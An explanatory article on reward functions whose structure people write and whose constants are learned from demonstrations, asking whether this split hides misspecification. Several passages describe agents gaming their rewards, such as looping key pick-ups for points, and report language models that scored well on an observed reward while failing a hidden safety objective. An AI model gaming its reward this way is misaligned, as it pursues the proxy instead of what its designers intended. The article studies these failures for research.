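# Rewards with human-written structure and learned constants: does the split hide misspecification?

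## What is a reward with a written structure and learned constants?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, such as a video game, a simulated factory or a conversation, and receives a number for what it does. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's task as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and training changes the policy to increase that sum. A racing agent that earns a point per metre of track and loses five for touching another car will learn whatever driving style earns the most points, even if its designers wanted it to drive differently.

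Designers would like the reward function to be the true reward, the one that expresses what they want, but they do not have it in writing. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give the example of a racing agent that should "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". Most people can recognize sportsmanship, but very few could write a formula for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its model that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy that approximates it. Designers do have examples and judgments, such as that one drive was better than another or that an answer was acceptable.

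The gap between proxy and true reward matters when it changes which behaviour ranks highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. Doubling every number in the racing reward does no harm because the order of drives stays the same. Cutting the collision penalty from five points to a tenth of a point may cause misspecification by ranking a drive full of shoving above a clean one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes two standard cases, a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust and collects it again, and a boat in a racing game that loops for points and never wins the race. The problem persists in capable models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small safety puzzles into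 text tasks and reports that language models scored well on the reward they could observe but poorly on a hidden safety objective. Further training on the observed reward widened the gap.

### Sketches and holes

In a reward with a written structure and learned constants, a person writes the structure and an algorithm finds the numbers. This split falls between writing the whole reward by hand, numbers included, and having an algorithm learn all of it from examples, usually as a neural network that nobody can read.

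The vocabulary for this split comes from program synthesis, in which software writes programs. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed the sketching method from the mid-2000s onward, and *Program sketching* (2012) describes it at length. Programmers often know the general strategy of a solution but get the details wrong. So the programmer writes a sketch, a program that is complete except for marked gaps, or holes. For example, a sketch might set y to x times ??, where ?? marks a hole, and require y to equal x plus x. The software fills the hole with 2. The values that fill the holes are the constants, and a sketch with all its holes filled is a completion. For one encryption cipher, the method found over 1,024 integer constants after analysing only 600 candidate programs.

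Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, applied the sketch to reward functions. They reasoned that engineers can tell which events matter in a task and how those events relate, but have trouble setting "the right amount of reward" for each. For example, the task description doesn't specify whether unlocking a door should earn a tenth or half of what reaching the goal earns. An expert's behaviour may help settle such amounts, since an expert who takes a long detour to avoid an event shows roughly how bad that event is.

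Solar-Lezama's software includes a checker that has no counterpart for rewards. The software proposes constants, and the checker searches for an input on which the completed program breaks the requirement. That input joins the tests for the next attempt, and the process repeats until the checker finds no more failures within a set bound. If the sketch has the wrong structure, no completion passes, and the programmer finds out. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama reports that programmers easily forget choices that the solution needs, and that an unsolvable sketch can be harder to debug than an ordinary program. Rewards can't be checked this way because the requirement would be the true reward itself, and only demonstrations are available. Zhou and Li point out that perhaps no completion matches the demonstrations exactly, so their algorithm chooses the most likely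 one. It can therefore return a set of constants even when the sketch is wrong, without reporting a failure.

### Four forms of the split

The simplest form is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measured quantity that the reward may use, such as travel time or the amount of grass a robot crosses. The reward is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the reward of a mobile robot this way. The designer chooses the features, and the weights are the constants. Adding the terms together is also part of the structure, and it commits the designer to a fixed trade-off between features, so that a minute saved is worth the same amount of trampled grass on every trip.

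A reward program can express more because it can contain conditions and a memory of past events. In Zhou and Li's sketch for Door-Key, a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the agent gets a penalty of unknown size for dropping the key before it has unlocked the door, and no penalty for dropping it afterwards. Designers can also constrain the unknown values, for instance by requiring that no event give a larger reward than reaching the goal.

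In other systems a language model writes the structure. Ma and colleagues asked one for a set of short Python functions, each covering one component of good racing, such as progress along the track or avoiding collisions, and a list of weights that can be tuned afterwards. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, write the reward as R = f(r, θ), where r is the components and θ is their intensities. A language model revises r, and a numerical optimizer tries out values of θ by training agents in simulation and scoring the result. They separated the two jobs because language models are good at proposing components but weaker than specialised optimizers at setting numbers. Zhou and Li make a similar criticism of people. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026) also write the components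 and tune their weights separately. In these systems, people only describe the task and perhaps read the code.

Rubrics apply the same idea to written answers. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general formula, again a weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one earns 1.7 of 2.0 points, or 0.85. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues concede that such weights can be difficult to tune and suggest learned weights as future work. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani,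 Souri and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the fixed points with a fitted statistical model that treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about the answer's quality.

### Three sources of error

A structural error is one that no choice of constants can remove. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's reward is w times the amount of dust it picks up. If w is positive, it can keep earning reward by ejecting dust and collecting it again. If w is zero or negative, cleaning never increases its reward. No value of w works because the reward has no feature for the dust left on the floor.

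The constants can also be wrong even when the structure is sound. Suppose picking up the key in Door-Key earns a reward of 0.5 and dropping it too early incurs a penalty of 0.2. Each round of picking up and dropping then gives a net reward of 0.3, so the agent can keep doing this and never walk to the goal. Zhou and Li use this loop to warn against arbitrary values. A penalty above 0.5 stops the loop without changing the list of events.

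The remaining source of misspecification is the data. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, and later meets lava, which its designer had not anticipated. Suppose the reward has a feature for lava, but an algorithm learns the weights from drives over ground without any. Every weight on lava fits those drives equally well, so the learned value is arbitrary. Mistakes in the demonstrations also distort the weights. If a demonstrator strays onto the grass by accident, the algorithm learns too small a penalty for grass. In a harder version of the test, the designer never builds a lava feature, so the fault is in the structure. Whether the fault is in the weight or the structure, the robot may drive into the lava, and watching it do so doesn't reveal which one to fix.

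An older classification, by Pan and colleagues in 2022, partly overlaps with this one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists its three types as misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. Misweighting is a fault in the constants. Ontological errors, which use the wrong quantity to capture the intended concept, and scope errors, which measure over too narrow a domain, are faults in the structure. The classification sorts finished rewards by what is wrong with them, so it has no category for problems with the examples used to learn the constants.

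Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, varied structure and constants separately on KeyCorridor, a grid puzzle with a hidden key and a locked room. They started with a reward machine, a diagram of stages with a reward attached to each move between them, and set its eight values by hand. Agents trained on it had achieved nothing after five million steps. Agents did better when the machine could also count earlier events, such as how often the agent had opened a door before finding the key, even though the values stayed the same. Changing two of the values improved results further, and values inferred from an expert's demonstrations gave the best results.

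So both parts mattered, at least in this puzzle. But the curves only show how far agents got in a limited amount of training, so a poor result could mean either that the reward favours the wrong behaviour or that it favours the right behaviour but is hard to learn from. The versions could also be compared only because the puzzle has its own score for success, which a designer who lacks the true reward would not have.

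### Less error, or error out of sight?

The case for the split assumes that people get the structure roughly right and the numbers wrong, in which case learning the numbers removes error. Experience with program sketches gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Programmers left out choices they needed, and they at least had a checker to catch the omission.

Reviewers can read a reward's list of named features and object that it contains nothing about pedestrians. They can find little to object to in a learned weight of 0.37 for "overtaking", because it came from data and fits them. A designer who sets the constants by hand and sees the agent keep misbehaving may reconsider the structure. An algorithm that searches for the best constants finds the values that work best within the given structure, and a constant may drift from its intended meaning to make up for what the structure leaves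 out (absorption). The agent then misbehaves less often in tests, so the designer has less reason to examine the structure.

Ma and colleagues found something close to this in their racing game. They took the reward behind their best agent as a reference, picked two rewards from runs that had gone badly, and adjusted only the weights until each agreed almost perfectly with the reference on recorded driving. Then they retrained the agents. In one case the new weights improved performance. In the other, the agent finished higher in its races but collided more than they expected from the reference reward. Anyone who checked only the agreement between the rewards would have accepted both. Two cases are few, though, and the study was designed to test whether better weights are enough, not to investigate concealment.

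The question about the split therefore has two parts. The first is whether a reward with learned constants favours behaviour closer to what the true reward favours than the same structure with constants set by hand. The second is where the remaining error is. It may be in the list of features, which people read, or in the constants and in situations missing from the examples, which people seldom check. A reward with learned constants can be better overall than one with constants set by hand and still have faults that take longer to find.

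## How are the constants learned from examples?

A program sketch must meet a full specification, while a reward sketch only has to match a few recorded expert demonstrations. A small example of each method shows how this difference matters when the sketch is wrong.

### Filling holes against a full requirement

Solar-Lezama's loop of proposals and tests is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The software does not have to try every value on every input, because each proposal only needs to work on the few inputs collected so far.

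*Theory*, a set of University of Washington course notes, traces the loop for the earlier doubling sketch, written here as c × x. With no inputs at the start, any c will do, and the software proposes 0. The checker finds a failure at x = 1, where the program returns 0 instead of 2. Only c = 2 works for that input, and the checker finds no further failure, so the loop ends after two rounds. The notes also give a five-hole sketch of a function that returns the sign of a number. It has 243 possible completions if each hole can be −1, 0 or 1, and two counterexamples are enough to identify the right one.

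Now suppose the programmer keeps the sketch c × x but needs the square of x. The software tries c = 0, which the checker rejects at x = 1. It then tries c = 1, which fails at x = 2 because the program returns 2 instead of 4. The first input requires c to be 1 and the second requires it to be 2, so the software stops and reports that the sketch has no solution. Since no constant works, the problem must be in the structure. According to the University of Washington notes, the standard response is to widen the sketch so that it can express more programs.

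A verdict that a sketch works covers only the inputs tested. Solar-Lezama tested most of his programs for integer arithmetic only on inputs from 0 to 8, and had to check by hand that the results were correct for larger numbers. The software also limits how often a loop in the program may repeat, so it sometimes reports failure for a sketch that has a solution.

### A reward sketch with five holes

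Zhou and Li's method, Programmatic Reward Design by Example, takes a sketch, a set of constraints on its holes, and demonstrations. For Door-Key, a hand-written function labels each step of a run, for instance as "unlock door" or "drop key". The sketch, which has five holes, turns each label and the history before it into a reward.

| Hole | Event | When the value applies |
|---|---|---|
| ?1 | Reaching the goal | Always |
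| ?2 | Unlocking the door | Always |
| ?3 | Closing the door | Until the penalties add up to more than ?2 |
| ?4 | Picking up the key | Before the agent has unlocked the door |
| ?5 | Dropping the key | Before the agent has unlocked the door |

A weighted sum can't express the rule for closing the door. Suppose unlocking earns 0.6 and each penalized closing loses 0.2. The first three penalties cancel the reward for unlocking, and after that the agent can close the door without penalty. Zhou and Li added this limit because a half-trained agent might otherwise learn to avoid the door permanently. As a side effect, ?2 sets both the reward for unlocking and the number of closings that are penalized. If an algorithm raises ?2 to fit one part of the expert's behaviour, it changes the other part too.

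### Constraints on the holes

The constraints exclude values the designer knows are bad. In Door-Key, no reward may exceed the reward for reaching the goal, and only the goal may earn more than unlocking the door. Closing the door may not earn a positive reward. Picking up the key and dropping it before using it may not earn a positive total reward (?4 + ?5 ≤ 0).

The rule about the key prevents the loop described earlier, in which an agent earns 0.5 for picking up the key and loses 0.2 for dropping it, gaining 0.3 every two steps. If unlocking earns 0.6 and the goal earns 1, an agent that does the task properly collects 0.5 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.1 before the episode ends. The looping agent matches that total after 14 steps and has 30 points after 200. Training normally gives later rewards less weight, but even with the 1% reduction per step that Zhou and Li use, an endless loop is worth about 15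 points. These values respect the ranking of goal, unlocking and everything else, so only the rule about the key excludes them.

People write the constraints too, and can get them wrong. Zhou and Li describe one of theirs as keeping the penalty for closing the door mild, but the inequality printed next to that description, ?2 + ?3 ≤ 0, makes the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking. Together with the limit in the sketch, it would cancel the penalty from the first closing onward unless the two values added up to exactly zero. The same inequality appears in Zhou and Li's paper on reward machines. It may be a misprint that was never in the software. If the software used it, though, the results would probably look much the same, because an agent can solve the puzzle without ever closing the door. A reviewer would have to work through the arithmetic to notice the error.

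### From constants to predicted behaviour

To learn from demonstrations, the algorithm needs a link between a set of constants and the behaviour it would lead to. A trajectory is the record of one run, with every situation and action in order. Zhou and Li assume that a trajectory τ becomes more probable the more reward a completion l gives it:

p(τ | l) = p(τ) · exp(l(τ)) / Z

Here l(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, p(τ) is its probability under the rules of the environment alone, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

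Under the faulty constants, ten rounds of picking up and dropping the key add 3 points, so runs with that detour should be about 20 times as common as otherwise equal runs without it. An expert who never makes the detour is strong evidence against those constants. If the penalty for dropping the key is 0.7, the same ten rounds lose 2 points and such runs should be about seven times rarer than direct ones, which fits the expert much better. A penalty of 5 would fit better still, so the demonstrations are evidence that the penalty is large but leave its size ambiguous.

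The ideal completion, in Zhou and Li's definition, gives every trajectory the same probability as the expert does.

### The training loop

The algorithm works toward that ideal by training two models against each other. One is a discriminator, trained to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's. It uses a neural network f that assigns a reward to each step without using the sketch. The discriminator puts the probability that a step came from the expert at exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(l)), where l is now the completion's reward for that step. If the network gives a step a reward of 1 and the completion gives it 0, the probability is 73%. If both give the same reward, it is 50%.

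The opposing model is a sampler, a small neural network that proposes constants. Neural networks usually learn by following the slope of an error, but the slope of a reward program is often useless because its conditions make the output jump. The sampler avoids the problem by trying out many values. For each hole it holds a bell curve with a centre and a width, and it draws candidate values from these curves. Each round of training then goes as follows:

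1. The agent plays a number of episodes. The completion at the centre of the bell curves supplies the rewards, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy.
2. The sampler draws 16 sets of constants. The software calculates what each set would have paid for the recorded episodes and estimates how common those episodes would be under it, which saves training 16 separate agents.
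3. The network f changes so that the discriminator labels more trajectories correctly.
4. The sampler moves its bell curves toward the sets of constants that lead the discriminator to make more mistakes.

The last step adds the constraints. In theory, a completion that breaks one has probability zero. But a bell curve covers all numbers, so some draws could always break a constraint, and the penalty would always be infinite. Zhou and Li therefore check only the centre of the curves and give any violation there a weight of 100 million. This makes a violation in the final completion unlikely but still possible.

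Zhou and Li's loop runs for a preset number of rounds and returns the centre of the bell curves as the learned constants. Solar-Lezama's loop runs until a program passes or no constants are left.

### Results in three puzzles

Zhou and Li tested the method on Door-Key, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid puzzles. In ObstructedMaze, boxes hide the keys and balls block the locked doors. The agent sees at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it. By default it earns a reward only for finishing the task, which makes learning slow because it may wander for a long time before it first finishes. Zhou and Li also used this default reward, at most 1 per episode, as the test score.

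With ten demonstrations from a small version of each puzzle, the method produced good agents in fewer steps than training on the default reward. GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn from demonstrations using neural networks and no sketch, scored close to zero in Door-Key and also failed in KeyCorridor. The learned rewards also carried over to larger puzzles. Constants learned in a two-room maze helped to train agents in a maze with up to nine rooms faster than the default reward did.

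The number of demonstrations made little difference in Door-Key and KeyCorridor, where one worked as well as ten. In ObstructedMaze, the results held up with as few as six demonstrations but dropped sharply with fewer. Zhou and Li rightly present this as efficient use of examples, but it also suggests that the examples didn't need to contribute much. A competent run through Door-Key needs one pick-up, one unlocking and one arrival at the goal. It may contain no dropped key and no closed door, so it can hardly determine five values. The sketch and the constraints had already narrowed the choice, and many of the remaining completions were probably good enough for the puzzle.

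### Symbolic reward machines

Zhou and Li's later method replaces the program with a symbolic reward machine, the kind of reward machine that can also count earlier events. The machine's conditions and rewards can both contain holes.

The machine for KeyCorridor uses the counts to handle exploration. The agent has to open doors to find the key. It may never search if opening doors earns no reward, but if every opening is rewarded, it may keep opening doors instead of finding the key. The machine therefore rewards opening doors only until the sum of these rewards is about to exceed the reward for finding the key. It later deducts that sum from the reward for the key, so the agent can't increase its total reward by searching longer.

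The learning method is hierarchical Bayesian, meaning that it infers the constants through an intermediate layer of uncertain quantities, in this case rewards equal to the machine's output plus random noise. A neural network f again learns to separate the expert's trajectories from the agent's, but an extra term in its training keeps its rewards close to the machine's. The sampler then adjusts the constants to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of rewards. The constants are therefore fitted to the network's rewards rather than directly to the task of telling the expert's trajectories from the agent's.

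On the same three puzzles, this method also learned faster than training on the default reward, while GAIL and GAN-GCL again stayed near zero. One demonstration was enough even in ObstructedMaze, though Zhou and Li required an average score of only 0.7 there, instead of 0.8.

### How much of the work does the structure do?

In one set of ablations, Zhou and Li kept the sketch and the constraints but replaced the learned constants with random values that satisfied the constraints, using three random draws per puzzle. In a large Door-Key puzzle, agents with random constants learned faster than agents with the default reward. The structure and a few inequalities were enough to help, and learning the constants helped further.

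KeyCorridor gave the opposite result. In Zhou and Li's paper on reward programs, agents with random constants needed more steps than agents with the default reward, and in their paper on reward machines, agents with random constants achieved nothing. A sensible structure with poor constants can therefore be worse than no structure. In the nine-room maze, agents with random constants kept up at first, but their scores tended to fall as training went on. They may have been learning to collect rewards without finishing the maze. The rewards also shrank each time an agent returned to a familiar situation, which may have contributed.

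The constraints mattered more in the harder puzzles too. Without any constraints, both methods still solved the small Door-Key puzzle, though more slowly, but the reward machines for KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze did not reach high scores. Zhou and Li also tried a weaker version that fixed only whether each value was positive or negative and dropped the comparisons between values. In KeyCorridor, this made training less stable for the reward program but faster for the reward machine. Zhou and Li conclude from the faster training that their comparisons, which they had written as common sense about the task, had excluded some good values. Without this experiment, the problem would have gone unnoticed.

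The experiments that come closest to testing a wrong structure compare three designs for ObstructedMaze. Whenever the agent unlocks a door, the original design cancels the rewards it gave since the last unlocking and rewards only the actions that helped, such as opening the box with the right key. One alternative omits this step. The other also omits it in the reward-machine version, and limits the total reward for opening and unlocking doors. In the reward-machine paper, the original design scored highest in the two-room maze, where the algorithm had learned the constants. Both alternatives beat it in the nine-room maze, so choosing a structure by its results in the small maze would have meant using the worst of the three in the large one. Zhou and Li suspect that cancelling rewards left the agent with too little guidance in the larger maze.

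All three designs are still reasonable attempts by people who knew the puzzle well. Each one covers the events that matter and rewards progress toward the target. Neither paper tests a sketch that omits a necessary event or rewards a harmful one, so the experiments show that constants are easy to learn when the structure is good, but not what the algorithm does when it is bad. The puzzles would have suited such a test because the default reward measures success independently.

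### A fit that always returns an answer

Zhou and Li had little choice but to relax their goal from an exact match with the expert to the most likely completion. The exponential in their formula is never zero, so any completion with finite constants gives some probability to every trajectory that the puzzle allows. Ten demonstrations contain at most ten different trajectories and give all others a probability of zero. An exact match is therefore impossible however good the sketch is, so the lack of one doesn't show that the sketch is misspecified.

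The relaxed goal doesn't require an exact match, so the algorithm no longer reports failure when it can't find one. If a designer forgets the line about dropping the key in Door-Key, picking up the key still earns ?4 but dropping it carries no penalty. Any positive value of ?4 then rewards the agent for picking up and dropping the key forever. The algorithm would run for the usual number of rounds and return four constants instead of five. Its final score might be lower than with the complete sketch, but the designer has no complete sketch to compare it with, and the score also depends on how well the discriminator trained.

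A stricter criterion doesn't necessarily help. The Zhou and Li paper on reward machines defines a solution as a set of constants under which the expert earns at least as much reward as any other policy. If all the constants are zero, every policy earns zero and the condition holds. The Door-Key constraints also hold, because each allows equality. So any sketch that draws its rewards only from its holes has a solution, however badly it describes the task, unless its constraints prevent the holes from all being zero.

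More recent methods automate the structure as well, and some recover part of what the counterexample loop offered. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write complete reward programs from expert and random trajectories. The model repeatedly revises the programs that best separate expert from random trajectories, using examples that those programs score incorrectly. An agent then trains on the best program, and its trajectories join the negative examples, so the next programs have to stop rewarding any loophole the agent found. In four simulated robot tasks with GPT-4o as the language model, agents trained on the resulting rewards scored 77% to 97% as high as agents trained on the true reward.

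The agent takes the place of the checker here, but it only finds the loopholes it happens to learn, and the method returns the best program it finds, whatever its score. When a program separates the recorded trajectories well but still produces a poor agent, Sapora and colleagues assume that the reward gives too little guidance along the way, and ask the language model to make it rise steadily over the expert's run. That is often a sensible guess, but a reward for the wrong thing can produce the same symptom, and smoothing the reward would not correct it.

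In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the structure in an outer loop, and a numerical optimizer fits the thresholds and weights to as few as five demonstrations in an inner loop. A poor fit can therefore lead to a new structure, which Zhou and Li's algorithm cannot propose. The method also limits the damage from a wrong structure. The learned program estimates how far the task has progressed instead of rewarding events, and the agent receives the change in that estimate plus a simple signal for success. If holding the key counts as 0.5 of progress, picking it up adds 0.5 to the reward and dropping it subtracts 0.5, so the loop from Door-Key yields no net reward and nobody has to write a constraint against it.

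This technique, potential-based reward shaping, is proven to ensure that the best policy under the combined reward is also a best policy under the success signal alone. Errors in the program can therefore slow the agent's learning, but they don't change which behaviour ranks highest. The guarantee depends on someone supplying a correct success signal. That is realistic for a robot that inserts a peg or opens a box, but not for sportsmanship in a racing game, where a correct signal would already be a large part of the true reward.

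Searching over structures also can't supply a missing measurement. The programs in Xu and colleagues' method receive the tracked motion of points on the gripper and the objects, so they can't reward a gentle grip unless gentleness shows in that motion. Zhou and Li's sketches depend similarly on the function that labels events, because an unlabelled event can't earn a reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, says more generally that writing rewards as code shifts much of the difficulty to choosing features and getting reliable access to them. Code that does exactly what its author intended can still reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables leave out something important.

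## What if several sets of constants fit the examples equally well?

Several sets of constants can fit the examples perfectly and still disagree on other cases. The same problem arises in programming by example, where a user supplies a few inputs with the outputs they should produce and software writes a matching program. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, and starts with an exchange from a help forum. A user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from rows of text. An expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, which failed on a row without a bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen and failed on a row with a hyphenated name. The third looked for any characters in the pattern ???-???-???? and worked. A program that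 accepted only digits in those places, or only codes starting with 865, would have given the same results on this spreadsheet, though not on every other one.

Gulwani's software keeps the programs it finds that fit the examples and ranks them by simplicity, with general patterns above narrow ones. It fills each row with the top-ranked program's answer and highlights the rows where the programs disagree, so the user can check them. On more than 100 test tasks, users never needed more than four rounds.

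In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) have the software choose which inputs to ask the user about. Suppose the only example turns 2 into 4. One program doubles its input and another squares it, so both fit. The input 3 is called a distinguishing input because the first program returns 6 and the second returns 9. The user supplies the correct output, which rules out at least one of the programs, and the software repeats the search until all remaining programs behave identically. Samanta's lecture slides, *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, show that this loop can fail because no program fits the examples, or because the only one left is incorrect and fails a separate validation.

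According to Gulwani, distinguishing inputs are unsuitable for spreadsheets because they require too much from the user. The programs only have to agree on the rows in the spreadsheet. For the same reason, reward designers would like to stop before they have narrowed the constants to a single set, but they rarely have a list of the situations an agent will meet.

### Which rewards the data cannot separate

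In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how much ambiguity would remain with unlimited data. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a group of rewards but no further. They describe each group by the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes that leave the data the same |
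|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action while keeping the average; any change in situations the agent cannot reach |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | All of the above, and any other change that keeps the same actions best wherever the expert goes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least shaping with the same starting value everywhere, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and any change in unreachable situations |
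| Comparisons of whole runs with random errors | The same, except that multiplying the rewards does change the data |

The last two rows imply that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who makes none. Perfect answers show only which run is better. If the person errs more often when two runs are close in value, the error rate also shows how much better it is. This works only if the person errs in exactly the way the algorithm assumes and answers each question many times.

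A sketch removes much of this ambiguity because its few holes can't express most of these changes, but some ambiguity remains. In Door-Key, we could move 0.1 from the reward for unlocking the door to the reward for picking up the key, and raise the penalty for dropping the key early by 0.1. Every run that unlocks the door would keep the same total, ignoring the discount on later rewards and the rule about closing the door. So even unlimited successful demonstrations couldn't distinguish the two sets of constants.

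The ambiguity is harmless here because both completions favour the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues find that such ambiguity is usually harmless when the agent works in the environment that produced the data. Transfer to another environment is riskier. If actions have different consequences there, a reward can match all the original data and still assign any value to those actions. This result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and a sketch would again narrow the range of possible values. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, because each can reveal differences that the others don't.

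### One question for two completions

Consider a robot that crosses a garden, with the reward

r = −(minutes) − w × (metres of grass).

An expert once took a two-minute detour to avoid 10 metres of lawn, so 10w must be greater than 2. Many completions fit, including w = 0.3 and w = 1. Crossing the lawn loses 3 points under the first and 10 under the second, so the detour scores higher under both.

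A useful question is whether the robot should cross the same lawn or take a five-minute detour, because crossing is better at w = 0.3 and the detour is better at w = 1. Asking about a one-minute or twenty-minute detour wouldn't distinguish the two completions, since the one-minute detour is better than crossing under both completions and the twenty-minute detour is worse under both. With more candidates, algorithms typically choose the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

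If answers are always correct, "take the detour" rules out w = 0.3 and every other value below 0.5. If people make errors, the answer only shifts the odds. Under the exponential rule from the previous section, a person would choose the detour 12% of the time if w were 0.3 and 99% of the time if it were 1. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, that answer raises the probability of w = 1 to 89%.

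If the robot has to move before anyone answers, it can compare the worst cases. Crossing could lose 10 points and the detour only 5, so it can take the detour.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this kind of caution to rewards whose designer has written everything, weights included. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written weights as evidence about the true ones. The designer had certain environments in mind and chose weights that work well there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. The method models the choice as

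P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ is the written weights, w\* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. The expectation E is the true reward an agent would earn in M̃ if it followed the written weights, and φ(ξ) is the features of its run. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a probability for each possible w\*.

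Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations because an exact calculation would require planning a route for every reward the designer could have written. One approximation lets the agent follow the written reward in the training environment and treats its behaviour as β expert demonstrations. The written reward then gives the same information as demonstrations would, and leaves the same ambiguity about terrain absent from the training environment, such as lava.

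The robot plans with a sample of weights from this distribution. At each step of a possible route, it assumes the worst weights in the sample, and it takes the route with the best total. Using one worst-case set of weights for a whole route worked less well, probably because that set had to cover the worst case for every type of ground at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

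Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point for the rewards. In ordinary planning, adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change which option is best. Here, the amount may differ between sampled sets of weights, which can change which option looks safest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they measured rewards relative to typical behaviour in training, which gives the robot a reason to stick to what is familiar from training.

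The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had 5% lava. With a feature for each type of ground, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but now one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

The version without a lava feature better shows what caution can do about a gap in the structure. When the reward was a weighted sum of 50 raw sensor readings, the robot still avoided lava, because some of the weights that fitted the training behaviour penalized lava's readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the written reward literally could be misled when the classifier mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because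 it had to work out both the weights and its uncertainty about them from ground that was already classified. Caution can only help if at least one candidate reward penalizes the danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if the only features were the red, green and blue values of the ground, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one, and they wouldn't expect their method to work.

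The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

### Finding what the demonstrators neglected

Asking people about every uncertain constant would take a lot of their time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for the features about which the demonstrations gave little evidence. In their example, a robot arm learns to carry coffee across a table with a laptop on it. If the demonstrator's paths pass the laptop at varying distances, the demonstrator may not care about the laptop or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The model gives each feature a weight and a level of attention, and only their product affects the demonstrations. An unimportant feature therefore produces the same data as an important one that the demonstrator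 neglected.

Merker and colleagues use the spread of each feature as a warning sign, because a feature tends to vary more when people don't control it carefully. Since the normal spread differs between features, they first simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features. Their algorithm compares the real spread with these simulations and selects the most probable set of neglected features. A language model filters out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. When the algorithm fits the weights, it uses the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature and the original ones mainly as evidence about the rest.

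In simulation, the reward had four relevant features: the distances to the laptop and to a person, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The algorithm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, followed by up to five targeted ones. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test runs it ranked highest. Targeted requests generally recovered the true reward with fewer demonstrations than requests about random features. The results held when they added four irrelevant objects to the table.

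They then had 12 people guide a real arm by hand under three conditions. The robot only asked for a demonstration, first showed the route it currently preferred, or named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations per condition for each of two neglected features, 216 in all. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set, scores rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked and by 0.016 when it showed its route.

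Most of that advantage came from the analysis, which gave special weighting only to the demonstrations for named features. Without the weighting, those demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The gain therefore depended largely on an assumption about what people were attending to, and that assumption is part of the human-written structure.

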